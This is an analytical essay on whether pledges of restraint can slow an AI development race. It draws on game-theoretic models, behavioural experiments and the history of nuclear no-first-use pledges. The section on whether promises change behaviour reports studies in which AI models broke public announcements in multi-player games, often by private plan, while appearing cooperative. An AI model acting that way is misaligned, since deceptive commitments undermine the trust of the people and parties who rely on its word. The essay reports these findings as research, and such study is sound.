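Each of the five companies gets 2 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other four do, so without an agreement all five race and get 1. Suppose they can sign an enforceable pledge that binds only if all five sign. If the other four have signed, a company gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If any of the others has not signed, its signature has no effect, so a company never does worse by signing.

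All five companies may still wait, because one signature alone has no effect. Even a small drawback to signing, such as alarming investors, can then be enough to stop a company from signing. If signing lowers its payoff by 0.2 and success raises it by 2, a company should sign only if it sees at least a 10 percent chance that all the others will. If each of the other four has an independent 50 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them do is about 6 percent, so the company doesn't sign.

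A lower threshold prevents a single company from blocking the pledge, but gives each one a reason to let the others sign. If four signatures are enough and four companies have signed, the fifth gets 5 by staying out and 3 by joining. If only three have signed, each remaining company would rather sign and get 2 than let the pledge fail and get 1, but would prefer that the other sign instead. With a threshold of three, the companies that sign and hold back get only 1, the same as if everyone raced.

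Companies can be stuck in this way even when all of them say they want restraint. In September 2026, Axios described AI executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field because they could not safely slow down alone. Some companies might hold back as soon as another did, but the others would not find this out while all of them waited.

One company can break the deadlock by going first. Suppose that in the two-company game the discount factor is 0.9 and B can respond one period after A moves. If A holds back for two periods and B never responds, A loses 1 in each period, which has a present value of 1.9. If B responds and both then hold back forever, A's net gain has a present value of 17. Going first is therefore worthwhile if A sees at least about a 10 percent chance that B will follow. A would need to be far more confident if B might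 win the race in those two periods.

### A conditional walkout by AI researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the threshold idea to employees. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its premise is that many researchers worry about their work but feel powerless to change its course alone. It is modeled on a moratorium in which synthetic biologists agreed to stop work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

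Organizers would first survey researchers about which version of the pledge they could accept. A website would then collect signatures under real names, verify where each signer worked, and keep the names secret unless every company reached N signers. Until then, it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. Secrecy would make it less risky to sign a pledge that might fail. The public counts would show signers how close they were to the threshold, but low early counts could lead others to think signing was pointless.

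Requiring N signatures at every company makes the threshold hard to reach. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would is only about 21 percent. Researchers at the Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, and the proposal raises the question of whether Western researchers would take part if those researchers did not. In the United States, workers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal also had no reliable way to confirm where someone worked without a risk of alerting the employer.

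Nothing would force signers to walk out once the pledge took effect. Each might prefer to keep working while colleagues took the risk, and the main pressure to follow through would be that their names were public. Outsiders would struggle to check whether signers had kept the pledge, because a signer could comply by staying at the company and refusing everything except safety work. The public letter that employees signed in July 2026 asked much less of them. Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not call for a change of pace at that time.

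One reader of the proposal objected that even a successful walkout might achieve little if progress depended more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect. The reader also estimated that less safety-minded companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to join.

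## Models of AI races with safety pledges

In the games described so far, a company either holds back or races. Economists and AI researchers have also built models in which developers choose how careful to be, how fast to go or when to stop. Few include an explicit pledge, but most can be used to compare restraint by one developer with restraint by all.

### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures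 hostility, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also costs it ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by its chance of winning. Gain and cost balance when

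s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more hostility, and rises when skill matters more than cutting corners.

Knowledge changes the result. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
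|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the leader also cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge of skill is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer if skill matters little and hostility is low. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because only weak teams then cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

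Armstrong and colleagues did not include pledges in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's skill, with μ = 1 and e = 1. Without a pledge, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If one team binds itself to full safety, the other's best response is to raise its own level to about 0.82, since it can now win while taking less risk. The probability of disaster falls to about 12 percent, and the pledging team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. An unconditional pledge can therefore help the team that makes it, even if the rival promises nothing. The pledge still needs enforcement, because the team that made it would gain by secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.7.

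### When safety spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that have earned the highest payoffs. Pairs of players race towards a large prize. Safe players give up some payoff at every step, while unsafe players keep it and move v times as fast, but may lose everything in a setback.

Suppose a race is short, the prize for winning far outweighs the other payoffs, and unsafe players are v times as fast as safe ones. Two safe players then do better than two unsafe ones when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. But safety spreads through the population only when that probability is above 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the probability is between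 these thresholds, players would be better off if all were safe, but they learn to be unsafe.

Some players instead use tit-for-tat, a conditional strategy. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because the unsafe player gains a lead in the first step and a conditional player who then matches its speed never catches up. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, both kinds of safe player can displace the unsafe ones.

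Han and colleagues consider unsafe development better for the players as a group when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent. They reached the same thresholds when a setback also hurt the other player. Their measure of welfare leaves out everyone outside the race, so a 30 percent risk would count as acceptable even if the danger could kill bystanders.

### Signing, cheating and punishment

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added a reciprocal pledge to the short race. Before each race, two players can agree to be safe, and the agreement binds them only if both sign. There are five strategies:

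| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe if the other signs, otherwise unsafe; punishes a breach |
| Lenient signer | Yes | Safe if the other signs, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

Punishment cuts the pledge-breaker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe player. It also slows the punisher by 0.3 in one version and by 1 in another.

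Open risk-takers dominate when the probability of a setback is low. Punishing signers dominate in the lower part of the 33 to 78 percent range, where the pledge does the most good. They race against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing does not bring an easy win. Safe outsiders dominate at higher probabilities, where the danger is enough to deter unsafe development without a pledge. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender, some pledge-breakers survive. An outside institution that punishes breaches produces similar results, though the results are weaker when the penalty is halved.

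Reciprocity can also keep a race going. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two forms of tit-for-tat, which start either safe or unsafe and then copy the other player's last move. Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, but a player who is unsafe throughout and wins or ties has a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything. The most successful strategy is always unsafe at 10 percent, tit-for-tat starting unsafe at 60 percent, and tit-for-tat starting safe at 90 percent, so unconditional safety is not the most successful at any of the three risk levels.

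The 60 percent case leaves everyone worse off. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who stay safe can expect 59 units each, while two who start unsafe and copy each other race throughout and can expect about 27 each. These results assume that players reliably copy successful strategies. To fit the choices of 338 people, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much weaker and random changes of strategy more common.

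Evolutionary models suit a population that learns over many races, but there are only a few frontier AI companies, and they may have no chance to learn from a catastrophe.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. Each matches a quantity in the two-company games:

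- High trust: the rival is likely to hold back.
- Shared upside: mutual restraint pays well.
- Shared downside: mutual racing pays badly.
- Low exposure: holding back alone costs little.
- Low advantage: racing against a restrained rival gains little.

Small changes in payoffs can make companies more willing to hold back. In the assurance game, when the payoff for holding back alone is 0, a company needs to believe there is at least a one-third chance that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Raising that payoff to 0.5 lowers the threshold to one fifth. Askell and colleagues also recommended correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do.

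### Stopping first

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop permanently. Only further progress is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. Either company can stop there without an agreement, because its rival will see this and stop too. In one example, competing companies can reach about 3.5 units of development, while a company whose rival never advanced would stop at about 1.9.

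If news of a stop travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster. With faster news they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival would never stop. If trust is low, both race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. Slightly faster news can then make matters worse by encouraging each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, though much faster news makes stopping first worthwhile again.

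In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about skill increases the danger. Teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, whereas a company that learns its rival has paused can pause too. Announcing a pause may therefore reduce danger even where revealing how close the race is would increase it.

The other Fudenberg and Koh model, in which companies pace development instead of stopping for good, indicates when restraint must be conditional. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety work as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Mutual pacing can last if the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is at least

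(1 − g)(α − β),

and mutual racing can last if that danger is at most (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Between these limits, the threat that a rival will respond by racing can keep both companies pacing, provided that neither can hide its progress for too long. Above the upper limit, this threat is unnecessary because neither company gains by racing if each plans to pace whatever happens. At a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make it race.

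### A pause with a time limit

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The estimated probabilities of catastrophe are:

| What the countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
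|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

An unconditional pause by the leader is almost as safe as a mutual one if it lasts up to a year, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake. These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent probability of catastrophe.

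A mutual pause needs monitoring, because either country could advance in secret. Gan gives each country 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an undetected breach and 1.0 for mutual racing, which is also what a country gets if the other catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

Katzke and Futerman argued that imperfect verification could be enough because the race to superintelligence resembles an assurance game. In Gan's example, imperfect verification is enough even in a prisoner's dilemma.

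The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. After two years, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.7 months, compared with 12 at the start. Inspectors must therefore detect a breach sooner, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also verifiably do the same safety research, the limit at the original cost is 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

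The threat to resume racing must also be credible. Gan assumes a 40 percent probability of catastrophe if both race. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so the follower can cheat without retaliation. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing safe enough, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. Greater danger makes mutual restraint more valuable, but it can weaken the threat that enforces a reciprocal pledge.

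### Changing the assumptions

Gan took the risk estimates from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the countries' payoffs for illustration. In that scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if a single developer goes at full speed. If it were 25 percent, the agreement would be worth too little to justify monitoring beyond the first few days. The 18.9-month limit is therefore an example of how time can undermine an agreement, not a forecast.

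Results also depend on how much a company gains by arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where an early arrival improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. When the companies race, they devote 50 percent of their computing power to making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a head start mattered half as much, that probability would fall to 49 percent. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would cut the share of computing power devoted to making models more capable to 0.06 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

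One company that adopts this slow pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If a company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when it is worth less. A unilateral pledge therefore does not guarantee the helpful response in the two-team example above.

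Most of these models assume that rivals can observe the relevant behaviour, at least after a delay. Companies may find it easier to show how much they spend on safety than how safe their models are. If all three companies had to raise safety work from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so companies could respond in this way. Governments face a similar problem when they promise restraint in using AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, but notes that training sometimes fails to make models behave as intended.

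Most of the models also leave out government. A government could impose the common rule on its own companies, but a foreign rival six months behind would overtake them after about 13.6 months at the 0.06 percent research share. In the Gan model of two countries, the safest fixed research share that preserves the lead is 2.5 percent, which still leaves a 57 percent probability of catastrophe worldwide. A domestic cap on monthly risk raises the worldwide probability from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most when AI is already highly capable, which gives the unrestrained follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

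## Experiments on promises and conditional cooperation

Players in a model care only about the payoffs its author gives them. Experimenters can offer people similar payoffs in real money and test whether they also respond to a promise or to someone else's restraint.

### How many people match others

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave 20 tokens each to 44 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, where it paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens. A student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44, and one who gave everything while the others gave nothing earned 8. Giving nothing always paid best, as racing does in the prisoner's dilemma.

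Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for every average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, a die roll determined which student's table counted. The students played only once and anonymously, so nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only 4 of them matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less than the others did. Another 13 students gave nothing whatever the others did, and 6 roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less. One student gave a single token in every case.

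The pattern has replicated well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications, which together had more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common type and free riding was frequent, but people who gave more than a minimal amount unconditionally were very rare. According to FORRT's record for *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, a 2009 replication in Russia found that the shares of the other types vary between places. Conditional cooperators also differ from one another. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, identified a quarter of their participants as a distinct "strong" group.

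A reciprocal pledge therefore commits people to something many of them do anyway, but a few free riders can still make cooperation collapse. Suppose three people each give what the others gave on average in the previous round, while a fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Each gives less in response to the free rider, but this also hurts the other two cooperators. The same can happen among AI companies, because a company that starts racing because one rival is racing also puts pressure on those that held back.

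### Whether promises change behaviour

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then repay the trust or exploit it. Players who could send messages often made promises, and promises were associated with more trustworthy behaviour. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, arguing that people dislike letting down someone who expects them to cooperate and that a promise raises that expectation.

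Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that expectations could not explain the whole effect of promises, and concluded that people also value keeping their word for its own sake. Reputation does not seem to explain the effect either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the *Promises and Partnership* experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove participants' concern about what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

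The form of a promise matters a great deal. In Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises* (2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or no message. They behaved much as people did when they could not communicate, whereas messages in players' own words had worked far better. A company that signs a standard statement may likewise feel little obligation. Guilt is also a weak basis for a company's promise because the executives who must keep it may not be the ones who made it.

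AI agents may come to negotiate or make announcements on a company's behalf, and experiments give little reason to rely on their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each model saw every player's announcement and then chose its own action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two options, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to profit by doing so. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves.

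*When Agents Lie* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, separates a model's private plan, its public announcement and its final action over ten rounds. When the three models tested broke an announcement, they had usually planned to do so. Where deception was most common, more than 90 percent of broken announcements were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, which led to a payoff gap that appeared in the first round and lasted to the end.

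### Moving first

The Zurich payoffs show what a person would need from others to profit by giving first. A token costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4. If each of the other three then gives a fraction m of a token in response, the first mover gets back

0.4(1 + 3m),

which covers the cost when m is at least one half. About half the students were conditional cooperators, but most of them gave less than they saw others give. The six who matched only up to 10 tokens would help a first mover who gave a modest amount. Such a person might break even, while someone who gave all 20 tokens would probably lose money.

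*A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* assigned people to bargain as high or low emitters. Early unconditional cuts by high emitters were important for dividing the reductions efficiently and meeting the common target. But when high emitters offered ambitious cuts, low emitters tended to offer less, and each type took some advantage of the other's concessions. Letting some players commit themselves through side deals before the full negotiation did not necessarily increase cooperation.

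A leading AI company that slows down first could get the same mixed response, with rivals slowing down a little but less than they would have had to if the company had bargained. The response could even be weaker, because the climate players were dividing up a shared target and rivals in a race may not have one.

### Separate pledges and a common rule

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating in an experiment with 500 people in Munich. Groups of four could invest in a common project. In the main treatments the four had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. They could first negotiate in one of three ways:

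- Separate pledges: each person decides only their own contribution.
- A tailored plan: everyone must agree on a list of individual contributions.
- A common minimum: each person proposes one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal applies to everyone who takes part.

The common minimum is a reciprocal commitment. Nobody has to give more than they proposed, and the person with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising it. These were the average results, as a percentage of the investment that would have been best for the group:

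| | Separate pledges | Tailored plan | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, with enforcement | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Invested, with enforcement | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promised, without enforcement | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Invested, without enforcement | 34% | 34% | 52% |

Without enforcement, people making separate pledges promised more but invested less. The common minimum without enforcement produced slightly more investment than separate pledges or tailored plans did with enforcement. Enforcement added the most under the common minimum, at 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for separate pledges and 14 for tailored plans.

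Tailored plans did badly because only 43 percent of the negotiations over them ended in agreement. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four people the same payoffs, equal contributions became the obvious plan, and the tailored plan did as well as the common minimum (58 and 57 percent). Separate pledges still did worse, at 41 percent. A reciprocal commitment therefore did better than separate pledges in both settings, but the common minimum did better than tailored plans only when the parties were unequal.

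Frontier AI companies are also unequal, and there are about as many of them as there were people in each of these groups. They might find it easier to agree on one minimum share of computing power for safety work than on a separate duty for each company. But one participant can release everyone from the commitment by proposing zero, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that climate talks begin with a smaller club of willing countries. Between 82 and 88 percent of people joined the enforced negotiations. Those who stayed out could benefit from the others' investments, but they could not win a race and leave the others with nothing, as an AI company outside an agreement might.

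### Public reactions to broken promises

Researchers can use survey experiments to test for audience costs without waiting for a leader to risk incurring them. Michael Tomz provided the first direct evidence of these costs in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to use force and then backed down, and found that the president lost support under a wide range of conditions. Levy, McKoy and colleagues note in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that 72 percent of respondents based their disapproval on the president saying one thing and doing another.

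Levy and colleagues then tested a promise of restraint. They divided about 2,200 people into six groups and told them that one country had invaded another. In some groups the president promised to stay out and then sent troops, while in others he threatened to intervene and then did not. He lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out. Saying that new information had changed his mind softened the reaction, though this excuse helped him less after a promise of restraint than after a threat.

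An AI company that drops a pledge is likely to offer a similar excuse, such as a rival's unexpected progress. The experiment suggests that the excuse would reduce the damage without removing it. But the president's breach took the country into a war, while a company's breach may give its customers a better product. Chaudoin, in *Promises or policies?*, points out that audiences care strongly about the policy itself, whatever their leader promised. He designed a survey experiment on trade agreements to separate the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of these policy preferences.

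Other studies find that the loss of approval can be small or limited to one issue. *When do broken campaign promises matter?* (2025) reports four experiments with 7,030 people in two countries. Broken promises lowered politicians' ratings on the issue concerned but had little effect on their overall performance ratings. People also explained away promises broken by leaders on their own side. By contrast, Bonilla's *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability* found in two experiments on immigration and human trafficking that a politician's own supporters distinguished between kept and broken promises, while opponents did not. Her respondents took promise-keeping into account when asked about accountability but not when asked whether they approved of the politician.

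A foreign rival must also notice the penalty and take it seriously. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments facing threats from democracies do not perceive audience costs in the way the theory supposes. The Chinese government or a Chinese company might therefore give little weight to an American company's fear of public anger, even if that fear were real.

### People and AI models in a race game

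An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, whose evolutionary model appeared in the previous section, more closely resembles an AI race. They recruited 338 people online, who played the game from that model in pairs for at least five rounds, after which the race had a 20 percent chance of ending in each round. The winner received 100 units, while each round of development earned between 0.6 and 2.4 units.

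Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would make safer choices when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but they found no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe choices either.

A further, unplanned analysis found that the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move. These are correlations, since earlier moves by both players shaped what each did later.

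The experiment suggests that people may reciprocate restraint they can see, and that visible racing spreads in the same way. A company that is behind may be the hardest to persuade to hold back. The experiment did not test pledges, because the players could not make promises.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. People made the unsafe choice in an average of 56 percent of the first five rounds. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Each model's range of behaviour was also narrower than people's.

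Instructions mattered more than any of this. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the unsafe share rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company's AI agents may be about as restrained as the company tells them to be. Some models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those about how a move changed the state of the race.

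### Small payments and uncertain catastrophes

The Zurich students earned about $21 on average and the Munich participants about €20. People who give up a few euros to keep their word might not give up control of a decisive technology, so the percentages in these experiments are poor estimates of what companies or states would do. Participants also had no investors, boards or voters to answer to. However, companies could be more cooperative than the students were, because they know who their rivals are, deal with them repeatedly and can write contracts.

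Comparisons between treatments are more likely to carry over to AI governance than the percentages. Separate pledges do worse than a common minimum partly because one party's pledge doesn't raise anyone else's, whatever the stakes. But higher stakes would increase the temptation to break either kind of agreement if it isn't enforced.

In the experiment reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough money, but did not know exactly how much was enough. Together with earlier work, the results suggest that people act collectively only once they can locate the threshold to within somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of its value. Even groups that received an early warning did not reliably contribute enough to be safe. AI companies cannot yet say how capable a model must be before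 they lose control of it, so a pledge to stop short of that point may fail even if all the companies want to keep it.

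## The record of nuclear no-first-use pledges

Volunteers in experiments risk a few dollars by keeping a promise, but a government that keeps a promise about nuclear weapons may risk losing a war. A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. It leaves a state free to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Governments have made both unconditional and reciprocal pledges of this kind:

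| Pledge | Whom it protects | Stated exceptions | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Every state | None | Still official policy |
| Soviet Union, 1982 | Every state | None | Russia dropped it in 1993 |
| China and Russia, 1994 | Each other | None | A 2001 treaty repeated it |
| India, 2003 | Every state | Major chemical or biological attack | Still official policy, though ministers have questioned it |

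### China's pledge of 1964

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" (Government of the People's Republic of China, 1964). In the same statement it proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would agree not to use these weapons against each other or anyone else. China's own pledge did not depend on that agreement, which was never reached.

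China gave up little by making the pledge at the time. It had tested one device and had no missile that could carry a warhead to the United States, so striking first would have risked its own destruction for no military gain. Yoder's point about rising states applies here, since restraint by a weak state is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. China is much stronger now, and its government still states the pledge in almost the same words.

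### The Soviet pledge and its withdrawal

In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told a United Nations session on disarmament that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise took effect at once and did not require other countries to make the same promise. But Brezhnev added that the Soviet Union would take into account how the other nuclear powers behaved, which left him room to reconsider.

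The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO, which planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. The Soviet side would therefore have had the advantage if nobody used nuclear weapons first. Western governments mostly dismissed the Soviet pledge as propaganda and saw no change in the Soviet missile force to suggest otherwise.

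After Germany reunified in 1990, its government acquired the East German army's files. They showed that Warsaw Pact forces had prepared to use nuclear and chemical weapons at the start of a war in Europe, even if NATO was fighting only with conventional weapons. The files support the Western governments that disbelieved Brezhnev's 1982 no-first-use pledge, but they aren't conclusive. They record what officers planned and practised, sometimes before the pledge, and only the leaders in Moscow could have ordered a nuclear attack.

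Russia left the Soviet no-first-use pledge out of the military doctrine it adopted in November 1993. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the Russian army was shrinking, and Russia's conventional forces were now weaker than NATO's. Russia wanted the option to use nuclear weapons first, which NATO had kept when its own conventional forces were weaker. Keeping the pledge had become riskier for Russia, even though no rival had broken a promise to it.

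### India's exception

After its nuclear tests in 1998, India said it would not use nuclear weapons first, and its cabinet set out the policy formally in January 2003. India would use nuclear weapons only to retaliate against a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, but the cabinet kept the option of using them to retaliate against a major biological or chemical attack.

That exception gives India a way to deter such attacks but makes the pledge harder to interpret. India's government would decide, perhaps within hours, what counts as a major attack and who was responsible. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces, has refused to make a similar pledge and does not rely on India's.

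Indian ministers have also weakened the pledge without changing it. Defence Minister Manohar Parrikar asked in 2016 why India should bind itself, and his ministry said this was his personal opinion. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said in 2019 that India had kept to no first use so far, but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. A remark like Singh's gives a government some of the freedom it would gain by withdrawing a pledge, with much less damage to its reputation.

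North Korea made an even looser promise in 2016, saying it would not use nuclear weapons first unless a nuclear-armed aggressor violated its sovereignty. In 2022 it passed a law that allows a nuclear strike if the government judges that an attack on its leaders is imminent.

### A promise between two states

In September 1994, ten months after abandoning its general pledge, Russia made a reciprocal one with China. The two countries declared that they would not use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Their 2001 friendship treaty repeated both promises.

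The declaration added nothing to what China had already promised everyone. Russia gave up the option of first use against one neighbour, with which its relations were improving, and kept it against NATO. A state may find such a narrow promise easier to keep than a universal one. The targeting promise is almost impossible to check, because outsiders cannot see where a missile is aimed and its crew can change the target in minutes.

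China and Russia now take very different positions on first use in general. A policy brief from the Transatlantic Leadership Network (July 2026) contrasts Russia's revised nuclear doctrine, which followed its failure to win quickly in Ukraine, with China's campaign for no first use. The 1994 promise has survived this divergence, but no serious confrontation between the two countries has tested it.

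### How posture supports or undercuts a pledge

Rivals can compare a state's pledge with its nuclear posture, meaning the forces it builds and how it keeps them. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles must move and install them before it can attack, which takes time and may alert a rival. Storing warheads this way would hinder a state that planned a surprise attack much more than one that planned only to retaliate, provided that enough of the retaliating state's weapons could survive an attack. Separate storage can therefore work as a costly signal of the kind Yoder describes, in which an honest sender gives up less than a dishonest one.

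China's geography lets it keep missiles off alert in peacetime, and so send this signal, without losing its ability to retaliate. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out that China can hide launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas, so not even a large nuclear power could be sure of destroying them all.

Storing warheads separately from missiles is good evidence against a surprise attack in peacetime, but this evidence is weakest in a crisis. Analysts describe six stages through which Chinese forces move from daily readiness to a formal launch order. As tension rose, a state could install its warheads to prepare for either retaliation or a first strike, and the two preparations would look much alike. Separate storage also cannot show what a government would do while losing a war.

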